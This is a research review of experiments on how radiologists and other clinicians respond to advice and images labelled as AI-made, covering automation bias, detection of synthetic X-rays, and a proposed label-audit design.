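Wrong advice matters more for automation bias. For radiologists given wrong advice, the estimate is 0.32 − 0.29 = 0.03, again with a standard error of about 0.24, which gives an odds ratio between roughly 0.64 and 1.65. Since radiologists followed wrong advice about half the time, the AI label could have raised or lowered that rate by around 12 percentage points without the experiment detecting it. With correct advice, the two labels could have differed by up to about 7 points. These results rule out an effect as large as the 40-point difference between good and bad advice, but not one of 5 or 10 points, which would matter in a screening programme with thousands of readings.

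A label could also make physicians more likely to agree with any advice, which would help them when the advice is right and hurt them when it is wrong. The estimates for the internal and emergency physicians fit this pattern. The label associated with better answers when the advice was correct (a coefficient of 0.31) was also associated with slightly worse answers when the advice was wrong (0.31 − 0.51 = −0.20). Neither the 0.31 nor the 0.51 is significant, so chance could explain this. If the effect is real, it is a shift in the decision criterion, similar to the one Chiu and colleagues saw in models but far smaller.

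### The same cases with only correct advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, reused the eight cases and the two advisers but gave only correct advice. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians, fewer than the 128 of each they had planned. Each physician again saw advice from only one adviser. In some cases, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area on which the diagnosis was based. They dropped two cases from the analysis, one because the X-ray was normal and there was nothing for arrows to point at, the other because a technical fault had removed its arrows.

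This time the label had a significant effect. For advice without arrows, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.10 times as high with the AI label as with the radiologist label (95% interval 1.22 to 3.59). For advice with arrows, the ratio was lower, at about 1.2 (2.10 × 0.57), although the drop could be due to chance. In percentage terms, radiologists did 3.15% better under the AI label and the other physicians 4.22% better, but neither difference was significant by itself.

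Because the advice in this experiment was always right, a physician who accepted every suggestion without opening an image would have scored 100%. Diagnostic accuracy therefore measured only agreement with the advice, and physicians agreed somewhat more often with "CHEST-AI" than with "Dr. Johnson". This design cannot show whether they also got better at telling good advice from bad.

In the paper, the arrows produced gains of 5.66% for non-radiologists and 3.41% for radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's trade press article *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* attributed both gains to the label, overstating its effect, and noted that the gain for non-radiologists was significant.

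The ratings also changed between the two studies. In 2021, radiologists rated advice labeled as AI half a point lower than advice labeled as human, but in 2023 they rated it 0.02 points higher, which is effectively no difference. The 2023 paper's abstract says that physicians rated AI advice higher, but the paper's own analysis doesn't support this. Radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses under the AI label. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may expect an AI system to examine an image differently from a person, so its agreement is stronger confirmation.

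Their main explanation for the change in ratings is that the physicians in 2021 had seen the adviser make mistakes, and people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. To check this, they compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, the one condition that both experiments shared:

| Label | 2021, when two of eight suggestions were wrong | 2023, when all were correct |
|---|---|---|
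| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Radiologist | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Only the AI's rating was lower in the experiment with errors, as the explanation predicts. But the comparison is between two groups of volunteers tested two years apart, not randomised groups. Gaube and colleagues looked for differences in attitude to AI and self-reported knowledge of it, and found none that would account for the change. The explanation also requires physicians to have noticed the mistakes. They accepted more than half of them, though perhaps noticing the rest was enough to lower their rating of the AI.

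The two experiments may not disagree on accuracy. If the 0.32 from 2021 favours the AI label, it corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.4 for correct advice, which is compatible with the 2.10 found later. If it favours the radiologist, the experiments conflict, and the most obvious explanation is the presence of wrong advice.

### Reports that readers believed a machine had written

Doctors may also judge a finished report by who they think wrote it. In *Evaluation of GPT-4’s Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues (2023) asked four radiologists to score impressions, the short conclusions of radiology reports, without telling them who had written each one. For each of 25 chest X-rays, a radiologist had written one impression and GPT-4 had written three: one from the image, one from the radiologist's written findings, and one from both. The readers gave each impression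 up to 20 points for coherence, factual consistency, completeness and safety, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written it.

Impressions that readers believed a human had written averaged 18.11, and those they believed AI had generated averaged 13.41. Ziegelmayer and colleagues interpreted this as bias, and warned that AI texts might look inferior in unblinded studies only because reviewers know where they came from.

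But the readers formed these beliefs from the text instead of being assigned them at random, so a poor impression could lead a reader both to score it low and to guess that AI wrote it. In the preprint of the same study, Ziegelmayer and colleagues report that when readers identified an image-based impression as AI-generated, they cited a factual error as the reason 85% of the time.

| Who wrote the impression | Average score | Readers who guessed "AI" |
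|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 18.47 | 13% |
| GPT-4, from the findings | 16.95 | 61% |
| GPT-4, from the findings and the image | 15.54 | 63% |
| GPT-4, from the image alone | 10.97 | 87% |

As a rough check, if every impression had received the average score for its true author, regardless of what the reader believed, those believed to be human would still have averaged 16.96 and those believed to be AI 14.32, because the worst texts were also the easiest to identify. The gap without any bias would have been 2.6 points, more than half of the 4.7 points observed.

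The remaining 2.1 points might be bias, or readers might have guessed "AI" for each author's weaker texts. Ziegelmayer and colleagues point out that even the radiologist's impressions scored lower when readers took them for AI. But there were only 13 such judgments, and in about six of them the reader's reason was a perceived factual error, which would lower the score whoever wrote the text.

Beliefs about authorship depend heavily on how polished the text is. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), radiologists distinguished unedited AI reports from human ones with 85% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 46% when the AI reports were edited. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists saw diagnostic material from either an AI system or a junior colleague.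 They identified the source correctly in 26.8% of cases and wrongly in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest. Material like this would suit a proper test of labels, in which researchers randomly label each item "AI" or "radiologist".

Without such a test, researchers can suspect that the label biased judgments in either direction. The reviewers in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* knew which reports involved AI and strongly preferred them. In discussing its limits, the paper says this knowledge probably favored the AI through automation bias, and that a bias toward physicians' reports is more speculative. Ziegelmayer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their own data.

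### Label experiments since 2025

Recent experiments that randomise an AI label on advice about medical images seem to have used lay people instead of clinicians. The closest to Gaube's design is *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025). In each of its two experiments, 46 people recruited online looked at 196 X-rays of limbs, once with advice said to come from an AI and once with advice said to come from humans. The human advisers were described as other participants in the first experiment and as trained radiologists in the second. The advice was either "fractured" or "not fractured", and was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants pressed one of two keys to agree or disagree, under some time pressure.

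People answered more slowly when the advice was attributed to AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the first experiment, the label had no detectable effect on agreement. In the second, participants accepted correct "not fractured" advice 92% of the time when it was attributed to radiologists and 88% when it was attributed to AI. The label made no significant difference for images that did show a fracture.

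Van Maanen's team fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for "agree" and "disagree" until one of them reaches a threshold. They concluded that the AI label raised the threshold, so people wanted more evidence before answering either way, but gathered it from the image at the same speed. Such general caution differs from a decision criterion that favours one answer. The second experiment only weakly supports a higher threshold. Across the four combinations of right or wrong advice and agreement or disagreement, the estimated probabilities that the threshold was higher with the AI label were 82%, 31%, 70% and 83%.

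Seeing a suggestion at all matters much more than who is said to have given it. The general tendency to agree with advice was 5 to 30 times larger than the effect of the AI label. Gaube's physicians, who had a slower and much harder task, were also swayed more by this tendency than by the label.

Outside imaging, AI labels do lower people's opinions of advice. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 participants rated medical advice labelled as written by a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated advice labelled as AI-written less reliable and less empathic, by slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and adding a human to the label did not improve the ratings. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, a randomised experiment with an app for checking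 skin spots, a dermatologist's involvement did raise users' trust and their intention to follow the advice. Neither experiment measured what people went on to do.

### What readers say and what they do

The radiologists in the 2021 study rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but they followed it about as often. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a half-point rating difference may be too small to change a diagnosis, that the ratings may not have reflected what participants thought, or that participants may have given the answers they felt a good physician should give.

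Physicians have a social reason to avoid being seen to rely on AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism* describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians read about a physician who used no AI, used it as a primary tool, or used it to verify a decision. They rated the physician who used no AI most highly and the one who relied on it as less skilled. But Gaube's experiment was anonymous, which should have weakened any wish to impress colleagues.

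The questions may explain part of the gap. Two of the four ratings, on trust and on future consultation, were about the adviser rather than the advice. A radiologist could think the findings were fine, accept the diagnosis, and still not want to consult "CHEST-AI" again. Disagreeing also took more work than agreeing, because it meant typing another diagnosis, so a physician with mild doubts about either adviser could easily accept its diagnosis anyway.

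General surveys are even further removed from a decision about a particular image. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, only 24.6% of the Australian dermatologists who responded were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer, and 39.4% were unwilling. Those who were unwilling may still accept a wrong AI suggestion. Gaube's radiologists also thought less of the AI, and they accepted wrong advice about half the time.

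Clinicians sometimes appear to act on their distrust. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners looking for disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous change in the lining of the gullet, disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. The paper lists algorithm aversion as a likely factor, but it reports no figures for matching suggestions from a human, which the examiners might have disregarded just as often. Radiologists in the 2021 experiment rejected roughly one in ten pieces of correct advice, with no significant difference between the labels.

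Breast screening provides a stronger counterexample. *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* (Radiology Business) reports on a trial with nearly 55,000 women, in which radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human opinion than an AI's, even though the AI detected more cancers. Their decisions affected real patients, unlike those in an online experiment. But the trial did not randomise who was said to have flagged a mammogram. People and algorithms flag different images, and radiologists may have dismissed the algorithm's choices because they could see less that looked suspicious. They also had experience of the system and its false alarms, whereas Gaube's participants knew CHEST-AI only from a one-sentence endorsement.

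## Experiments on what readers are told about an image's origin

Gaube's experiments varied the supposed adviser but not the image's origin. The closest human evidence on origin labels comes from studies in which clinicians sort synthetic images from real ones after being told that the set contains both. These studies don't label individual images, whereas Chiu and colleagues tested models by labelling some images "edited by AI" and not others. But they do show how well clinicians can judge origin from the image alone, which is the evidence they would have to weigh against a false label.

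### Seven radiologists out of 17

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published the most widely reported of these studies in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the journal's publisher, 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them authentic. The abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints, describes three phases:

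1. The radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that GPT-4o had generated 77 of them.
2. They learned the purpose of the study and sorted the X-rays into authentic and generated.
3. They sorted another 110 chest X-rays, half of which came from RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays.

When asked at the end of the first phase whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) reported AI-generated images. RSNA's wording, "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", refers to the share of radiologists, though it is easy to misread as the share of fakes they caught. With only 17 participants, the true figure for radiologists in general could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. The measure also counts a radiologist who noticed one odd X-ray the same as one who suspected dozens. Most of the participants weren't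 looking for fakes. Blum, in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 76% of them hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays.

After the warning, the radiologists sorted 75% of the GPT-4o set correctly (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%), with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On the RoentGen set, they averaged 70%. RSNA's press release gives the range of individual scores there as 62% to 78%, but the abstract gives those numbers as the confidence interval, so RSNA probably confused the two. Four AI models scored between 56% and 85% on the GPT-4o set.

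The 41% counts people and the 75% counts judgments, so the two figures don't show that the warning raised detection from 41% to 75%. The 75% also combines fakes that readers caught with real X-rays that they accepted, and the abstract doesn't separate them. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. If that figure describes the GPT-4o set, readers caught about 80% of the fakes. Half the set was authentic, so an overall accuracy of 75% would mean that they called about 30% of the real X-rays fake. That is a large error rate, although it is an inference from rounded numbers.

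### A warning about the set and a label on one image

Under Bayes' rule, a warning about a set of images changes the prior odds equally for every image in it. A radiologist at work can reasonably assume that almost every scan is real. Once they learn that half the scans in front of them are fake, they should need much less evidence to call one fake and should expect to reject more real scans as a result. A high rate of false alarms after a true warning is therefore not in itself a bias.

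A label on one image works differently, because it adds a likelihood ratio for that image only. It gives the reader a reason to treat two similar scans differently, and it may make unlabeled scans seem safer than they are. If the label is false, the reader's error affects one particular patient.

A warning can also change how readers look at an image. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 16 radiologists view the same 60 chest X-rays twice, on average ten days apart. Half of the X-rays were synthetic images generated by RoentGen, from which another radiologist had removed the clearly unrealistic ones. In the first session, the participants didn't know that some images were synthetic and described what they saw. Their descriptions matched the findings in the original report for 55% of the real images and 59% of the synthetic ones, so the synthetic images conveyed disease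 about as well as the real ones did. In the second session, they knew that some were synthetic and correctly classified 86% of the real images and 74% of the synthetic ones.

An eye tracker recorded where the radiologists looked. For real X-rays, a score of how closely each radiologist's gaze matched the others' fell from 0.69 in the first session to 0.53 in the second. Looking for fakes apparently led them to examine even authentic images in more individual ways. The design can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the new task, though, because the radiologists were told about the fakes and given the new question at the same time. They had also seen every image before the second session.

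(The paper's abstract claims that radiologists identified 96.6% of the generated images as fake. That figure seems to come from pooling all 16 votes on each image, which helps when different readers miss different fakes. A radiologist working alone caught 74%. The paper also gives average values for sensitivity and specificity, 81.1% and 79.2%, that don't fit its own figures of 74% and 86%.)

An older experiment also compared readers before and after a warning. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues trained a network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists almost always read the altered scans as the attackers intended. After they were told about the attack, they still missed most of the alterations in a second set. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

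None of these designs can measure how often readers would have rejected real scans without the warning, because asking "is this real?" is itself a warning. For example, *MAGAN*, a paper on synthetic liver CT, reports that its two radiologists rejected 26% and 16% of the real images, and suggests that knowing about the fakes may have influenced them. That is plausible, but radiologists also make mistakes on hard images for other reasons. To test this explanation, researchers need an outcome they can record both with and without a warning, such as the diagnosis or a request to repeat the scan.

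### What overall accuracy leaves out

Two neuroradiologists in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* sorted 150 MRI images, half of them synthetic, and were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. They strongly favoured calling images real, giving that answer for roughly 83% of the real images and about 81% of the synthetic ones. A reader who called about four in five of all images synthetic would also have been right half the time, but would have rejected most of the real scans.

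Even papers that report the two rates separately can be confusing because they differ on which kind of image counts as "positive". *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* reports a "specificity" of 51.9% for its ten readers, meaning the share of fakes they caught. In most of the other studies, that would be the sensitivity. Based on the paper's totals, the same readers correctly identified 66.8% of the real scans and called the rest fake.

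Two studies from July 2026 report separate accuracy rates for real and synthetic images. In one, an online survey by Cronshaw and Williams at the University of Edinburgh, 182 radiologists sorted 10 real and 20 synthetic images. They correctly identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. They did better with X-rays (91%) and ultrasound (88%) than with MRI (77%) and CT (70%). The most convincing fake was a head CT, which 76% of them mistook for a real image.

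EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* explains that the Edinburgh researchers made the fakes by adapting a general image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with only 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan. Fakes made with newer tools would probably be harder to detect. The false-alarm rate is less certain than the number of readers suggests, because all 182 looked at the same ten real images, and a different ten could have given a noticeably different rate. The 8-point gap between real and synthetic images was not statistically significant.

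In the other study, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists viewed 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones. Every X-ray came with the patient's age and sex, the disease, and one relevant finding. Two recent general-purpose models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, made the synthetic X-rays. They generated some from text alone and made the others by adding the disease to a real patient's normal X-ray.

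The readers caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray. Across both types, they caught 45.0% of the fakes and called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. The table compares these results with the other studies of warned radiologists. Its last column uses the bell-curve model and the pooled rates to estimate how many standard deviations separated the evidence from real and synthetic images.

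| Study | Fakes in the set | Fakes caught | Real images called fake | All correct | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tordjman and colleagues, GPT-4o set | 50% | about 80% | about 30% | 75% | 1.4 |
| Wong and colleagues | 50% | 74% | 14% | 80% | 1.7 |
| Cronshaw and Williams | 67% | 75% | 17% | 78% | 1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 80% | 45% | 8% | 55% | 1.3 |

Wang's readers had much lower overall accuracy than Tordjman's, but the two groups separated real from synthetic images almost equally well, if the inferred rates for Tordjman's study are right. They differed mainly in how much evidence they wanted before calling an image fake. Wang's readers, who didn't know what share of the images was synthetic, called only 37.5% of them fake when the true share was 80%. Calling every image fake would have raised their accuracy from 55% to 80%, even though they would have rejected every real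 X-ray.

The last part of Wang's study also suggests that readers were reluctant to call images fake, not just unable to spot them. Each reader saw the fakes they had missed that were built on real X-rays, each beside its original, and had to pick the fake. They were right 79.1% of the time for the OpenAI model and 84.4% for the Google model, compared with 50% for guessing. One reader had missed 190 of the OpenAI model's 320 fakes built on real X-rays, then picked 187 of those 190 correctly. Side-by-side viewing makes small differences easier to see, so this isn't a pure measure of what readers could have detected the first time, but it suggests that many of the missed fakes contained usable evidence.

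In a hospital where fakes are rare, these rates would mean that most flagged scans were real. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans are synthetic. Readers with the rates inferred for Tordjman's study would catch 80 of them but also flag about 2,970 real scans, so fewer than 3% of the flagged scans would be fake. With the rates in Wang's study, they would catch 45 and flag about 750 real ones, so about 6% of the flagged scans would be fake. Clinicians would presumably become less suspicious as they found that nearly all the flagged scans were real. But a department that warned its staff about deepfakes without saying how rare they are could still create a lot of needless doubt.

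That doubt might also affect some patients more than others. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists mistook real X-rays for synthetic ones when the images showed devices such as pacemakers, catheters and surgical clips. People with implants tend to need more imaging than others, so suspicious readers could question the scans of the patients who depend on imaging most.

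Neither Tordjman's study nor the Edinburgh survey found that years of practice helped, although radiologists with a relevant specialism did slightly better in the survey (80.7% against 76.9%).

### Altered, processed or synthetic

Clinicians find it hard to tell a processed image from a fabricated one by eye. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues, 2025) asked 32 gastroenterologists to sort 24 colonoscopy images into three groups. Eight images were untouched, eight were real images that the researchers had flipped, rotated, cropped or recoloured, and eight were synthetic.

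The doctors correctly identified 51.6% of the altered images as altered and called another 24.6% synthetic. They also called 12.9% of the untouched images synthetic and 16.4% altered, so they misjudged 29.3% of the untouched images in total.

The doctors' success in recognising synthetic images depended on the generator. Every doctor recognised all four images from CycleGAN, an older type of network, as synthetic. For images from a newer diffusion model, they did so only 22.7% of the time. A combined average would suggest a moderate ability that the doctors didn't have with either kind.

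An origin label can sway doctors more when the image itself gives little evidence of its origin. If a diffusion image looks real to most doctors, they can't use its appearance to confirm a true "edited by AI" label or reject a false "hospital" label. With the CycleGAN images, a hospital label would contradict what they could plainly see.

### Ordinary clinical text

Wang's readers saw every X-ray with a description of the disease it was supposed to show. For the synthetic X-rays, the description came from the prompt used to generate them, so text and image usually matched. A reader who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung may look for the collapse, find it and feel reassured.

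Chiu and colleagues found a similar effect in models. Adding the basic record to the image often failed to improve detection and sometimes made it worse. On edited skin images, the smaller InternVL model detected 32.4% of the fakes from the image alone and 10.0% with the record. The larger model's rate fell from 9.6% to 0.6%. An ordinary diagnosis that fitted the picture seems to have been enough to make the models less likely to flag a fake.

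The low detection rate in Wang's study could partly reflect the same effect in people. It could also reflect better image generators, the use of real X-rays as a base, or the habits of the four radiologists. Wang and colleagues had no condition without the clinical text, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They describe the task as "label-informed" and warn against treating it as an ordinary diagnostic reading.

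### The name of a hospital

None of these reader studies varied the hospital name. Wang's team removed identifying details from the images and did not tell readers where the images came from. A direct test would show readers the same image and report under one of two randomly assigned hospital names and compare their readings. Several more familiar comparisons resemble this test, but each changes something else along with the origin.

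Researchers can test whether text changes radiologists' conclusions, as it did for the models that Restrepo and Lee tested, by having them read the same images with and without the patient's clinical history. The effect of a history can't serve as an estimate of the effect of a hospital label, though, because a hospital's name is much weaker evidence about the disease and doesn't indicate where to look. In a history, a fever makes pneumonia more likely, and pain at the base of the thumb shows where to look for a fracture. A radiologist who changes their answer after reading the history may be weighing this evidence correctly, or may see something they had overlooked.

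Readers can anchor on the conclusion of an earlier radiologist's report, whichever hospital the report came from, as readers in the veterinary paper did. To test whether the hospital matters, researchers would have to change only the report's letterhead, as Gaube and colleagues changed only the adviser's name.

When a patient transfers to another hospital, its radiologists may read the outside scans again. Their reading may differ from the first for reasons other than distrust of the first hospital. The second radiologist may be a specialist, may have later test results, and may know why the patient moved. Transferred patients also tend to be difficult cases, on which any two radiologists would disagree more often. Agreement doesn't rule out distrust, since a radiologist who distrusts a hospital may still find that its report was right. Second readings would be better evidence about distrust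 if the receiving hospital hid the origin of a random half of the outside scans and kept the history and choice of reader the same for both halves.

Some direct evidence on institutional labels comes from experiments with health text. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Xie and Li in which 120 participants had more trouble recognising AI-generated health news when it came from an authoritative source. One would expect a hospital label on a fake scan to have a similar effect, since the source made people less suspicious of synthetic content. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues found that corrections of false health claims worked better when they came from a government health authority than from a chatbot or an unnamed source.

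But these participants judged written claims about health, which many people cannot independently check, whereas a radiologist can examine the scan. The same review covers a test of 20 language models by Omar and colleagues, in which appeals to authority raised acceptance of false medical information only from 31.7% to 34.6%. The models accepted false recommendations much more often in clinical records than in social media posts. The form of a document may therefore matter more than the authority it names, and an experiment that compared a formal hospital record with a bare image could not separate the two effects.

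The label in Chiu's audit, "Source: Hospital", would probably have little effect on radiologists, who already assume that scans come from hospitals. Telling them whether a file came from their own hospital, an unfamiliar clinic or the patient seems more likely to sway them. Some of that effect could be reasonable, because there is more opportunity to tamper with a file that a patient has handled.

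### Giving the model audit to radiologists

With a few changes, Chiu's paired design could answer the question for clinicians. The table adapts the design's five conditions and adds one with a neutral line and one with an unfamiliar clinic. Every row after the second uses the same basic record.

| Text beside the image | Compare with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| None | Basic record | Whether an ordinary diagnosis makes readers more or less suspicious |
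| Basic record: age, sex and diagnosis | (the baseline) | |
| Record and a neutral line, such as an archive number | Basic record | Whether any extra line changes judgments |
| Record and the reader's own hospital | Neutral line | Whether a familiar origin reassures |
| Record and an unfamiliar clinic | Own hospital | Whether readers trust one origin over another |
| Record and "AI-preprocessed" | Neutral line | Whether readers mistake routine processing for fabrication |
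| Record and "Edited by" a named AI tool | Neutral line | How far an explicit claim can move them |

Unlike a model, a radiologist may recognise an image from an earlier viewing. Each radiologist should therefore see each image once, with one of the seven texts, and the researchers should rotate the texts so that every image appears with all seven across the group. This design measures the average effect of each text. To find out whether a different text changes an individual's reading, the researchers could ask the radiologists to read some images again several weeks later. Half of those images should keep the same text, because radiologists sometimes contradict themselves even when nothing has changed.

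The radiologists should first diagnose one set of images, with the labels present but no mention of authenticity, and then judge whether the images in another set are real. If the researchers asked about authenticity after every diagnosis, the first such question would warn the radiologists about all the images that followed. An explicit editing label also gives some warning, so a separate group should diagnose the images without seeing such a label.

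The set needs both genuine and synthetic images, with the results for each reported separately. The fakes should be moderately hard to detect, so that readers could miss more of them when they carry a hospital label. The fakes that Wang's models generated from text alone would be about right, since radiologists caught between 49% and 64% of them, depending on the model.

In the main part of the experiment, each label would appear equally often on real and synthetic images, as in Chiu's audit. A second group could learn how reliable the labels are, to test whether readers change their answers more than a label justifies. For example, if 40 of 200 images were synthetic, and the editing label appeared on 32 of these and on 32 of the 160 real ones, a synthetic image would be four times as likely as a real one to carry the label. If readers who see a certain image without the label put the chance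 that it is synthetic at 20%, readers who see it with the label should say about 50%. An average answer of 80% would show a bias towards the label, and an average of 25% would show that readers gave it too little weight.

The number of judgments needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If radiologists normally reject 15% of genuine images, an experiment would need about 900 judgments of genuine images in each condition to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise to 20%. The real number would be higher because judgments by the same reader, or of the same image, tend to be similar. A rise of 61 percentage points, the average among Chiu's models, would be obvious within a few dozen judgments. A small pilot could therefore show whether radiologists react as strongly as the models did, but it could easily miss a smaller effect that still harmed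 patients.

Several outcomes are worth recording besides the verdict on authenticity:

- the diagnosis, including the location of the finding and its severity
- the reader's estimate, from 0% to 100%, that the image is synthetic
- the written description of the image
- the time taken, and where the reader looked
- any action the reader would take, such as repeating the scan or calling the hospital that sent it
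- whether the reader remembers the label at the end

The written description would show whether the label had changed what readers reported seeing, as it did in some of Chiu's models. A radiologist might instead describe the image the same way and add that its origin needs checking, which would give the next doctor an accurate description and a reason for caution. The question about memory would help interpret a null result by distinguishing radiologists who noticed the label but weren't swayed from those who never noticed it.

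## Experiments with wrong AI suggestions

Radiologists in Gaube's 2021 experiment followed wrong advice about half the time, and it made no clear difference whether the advice was attributed to AI or to a human. Other experiments present every suggestion as coming from AI and vary whether it is right. They can't show whether clinicians are responding to AI in particular or would anchor on any advice, but they measure more directly how a faulty system affects clinicians' judgment.

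### Twelve wrong grades out of 40

In the best-known of these experiments, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The category largely determines whether a woman gets a biopsy, an earlier follow-up or neither.

The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram. They believed an AI system had suggested it, but the researchers had chosen it. The interface imitated a real product and included a heatmap that the radiologists could switch on and off. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

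The table adds each group's average experience of reading mammograms, from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Readers | Mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
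| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow wrong suggestions that were too high. Dratsch's score for this tendency averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Following a suggestion that is too high leads to unnecessary tests, while following one that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis.

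When the suggestions were right, the inexperienced readers did almost as well as the experts. The suggestions may have raised them to that level, but we can't confirm this from the experiment because nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged.

### What the wrong suggestions cost

The cost of wrong suggestions depends on how common they are. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, Dratsch's figures imply that an inexperienced reader's accuracy will be:

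79.7% − (*e* × 59.9 points)

Compared with a system that is always right, one that is wrong 30% of the time therefore lowers an inexperienced reader's accuracy by 18 points, and one that is wrong 5% of the time lowers it by 3. For very experienced readers, the drops are 11 points and just under 2. These figures hold only if readers respond to each error in the same way however rare errors are. Readers might check a more reliable system less carefully, and each of its errors would then lower their accuracy more.

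These figures compare a faulty system with a perfect one, so they don't show whether radiologists would do better without the faulty one. With a system that was wrong 30% of the time, the inexperienced readers would have graded about 62% of mammograms correctly. That system would have lowered their overall accuracy only if they could have graded more than 62% correctly unaided.

A more recent experiment gives a rough idea of how Dratsch's inexperienced readers might have scored without AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging graded mammograms without AI and chose the same category as an expert panel 46.6% of the time. If Dratsch's inexperienced readers were about as accurate, even the faulty system would have raised their accuracy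 by 15 points. The two experiments used different mammograms and reference standards, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a 60-point drop in accuracy on wrong suggestions is compatible with an overall benefit.

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. The inexperienced readers averaged about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The inexperienced readers rejected about six of the 28 right suggestions and correctly graded only two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, so they would have made fewer mistakes by trusting the system more.

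This makes it harder to call the readers' behaviour automation bias. They had seen the system get ten out of ten right. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. With so little confidence in themselves, they had good reason to defer. They could still have been biased on particular mammograms that clearly contradicted the suggestion. A simple count of correct grades also gives a trivial error and a missed cancer the same weight.

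### False marks on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the unaided reading that Dratsch's experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 MR scans of the brain's blood vessels. They read each scan once with marks from a commercial product, mdbrain, and once without, at least four weeks apart.

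Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, most often on a harmless loop in a vessel, but the radiologists didn't know this. Before the first session, they saw five examples in which the software was right, and Kim and colleagues told them to look at its marks before the original images. They then rated each section of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

| | Residents | Board-certified radiologists | Board-certified neuroradiologists |
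|---|---|---|---|
| False findings rated "certainly absent", without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended for false findings, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| The same, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Real aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| The same, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Only the residents' responses to the false marks changed significantly. Moving from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" is a loss of confidence, not a wrong diagnosis, so the first two rows overstate the number of new errors. But the residents recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans for these false findings.

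The software helped the same three residents find more of the 12 real aneurysms, raising their combined detections from 25 of 36 to 36 of 36. It also led them to make 12 more unnecessary recommendations for MRI.

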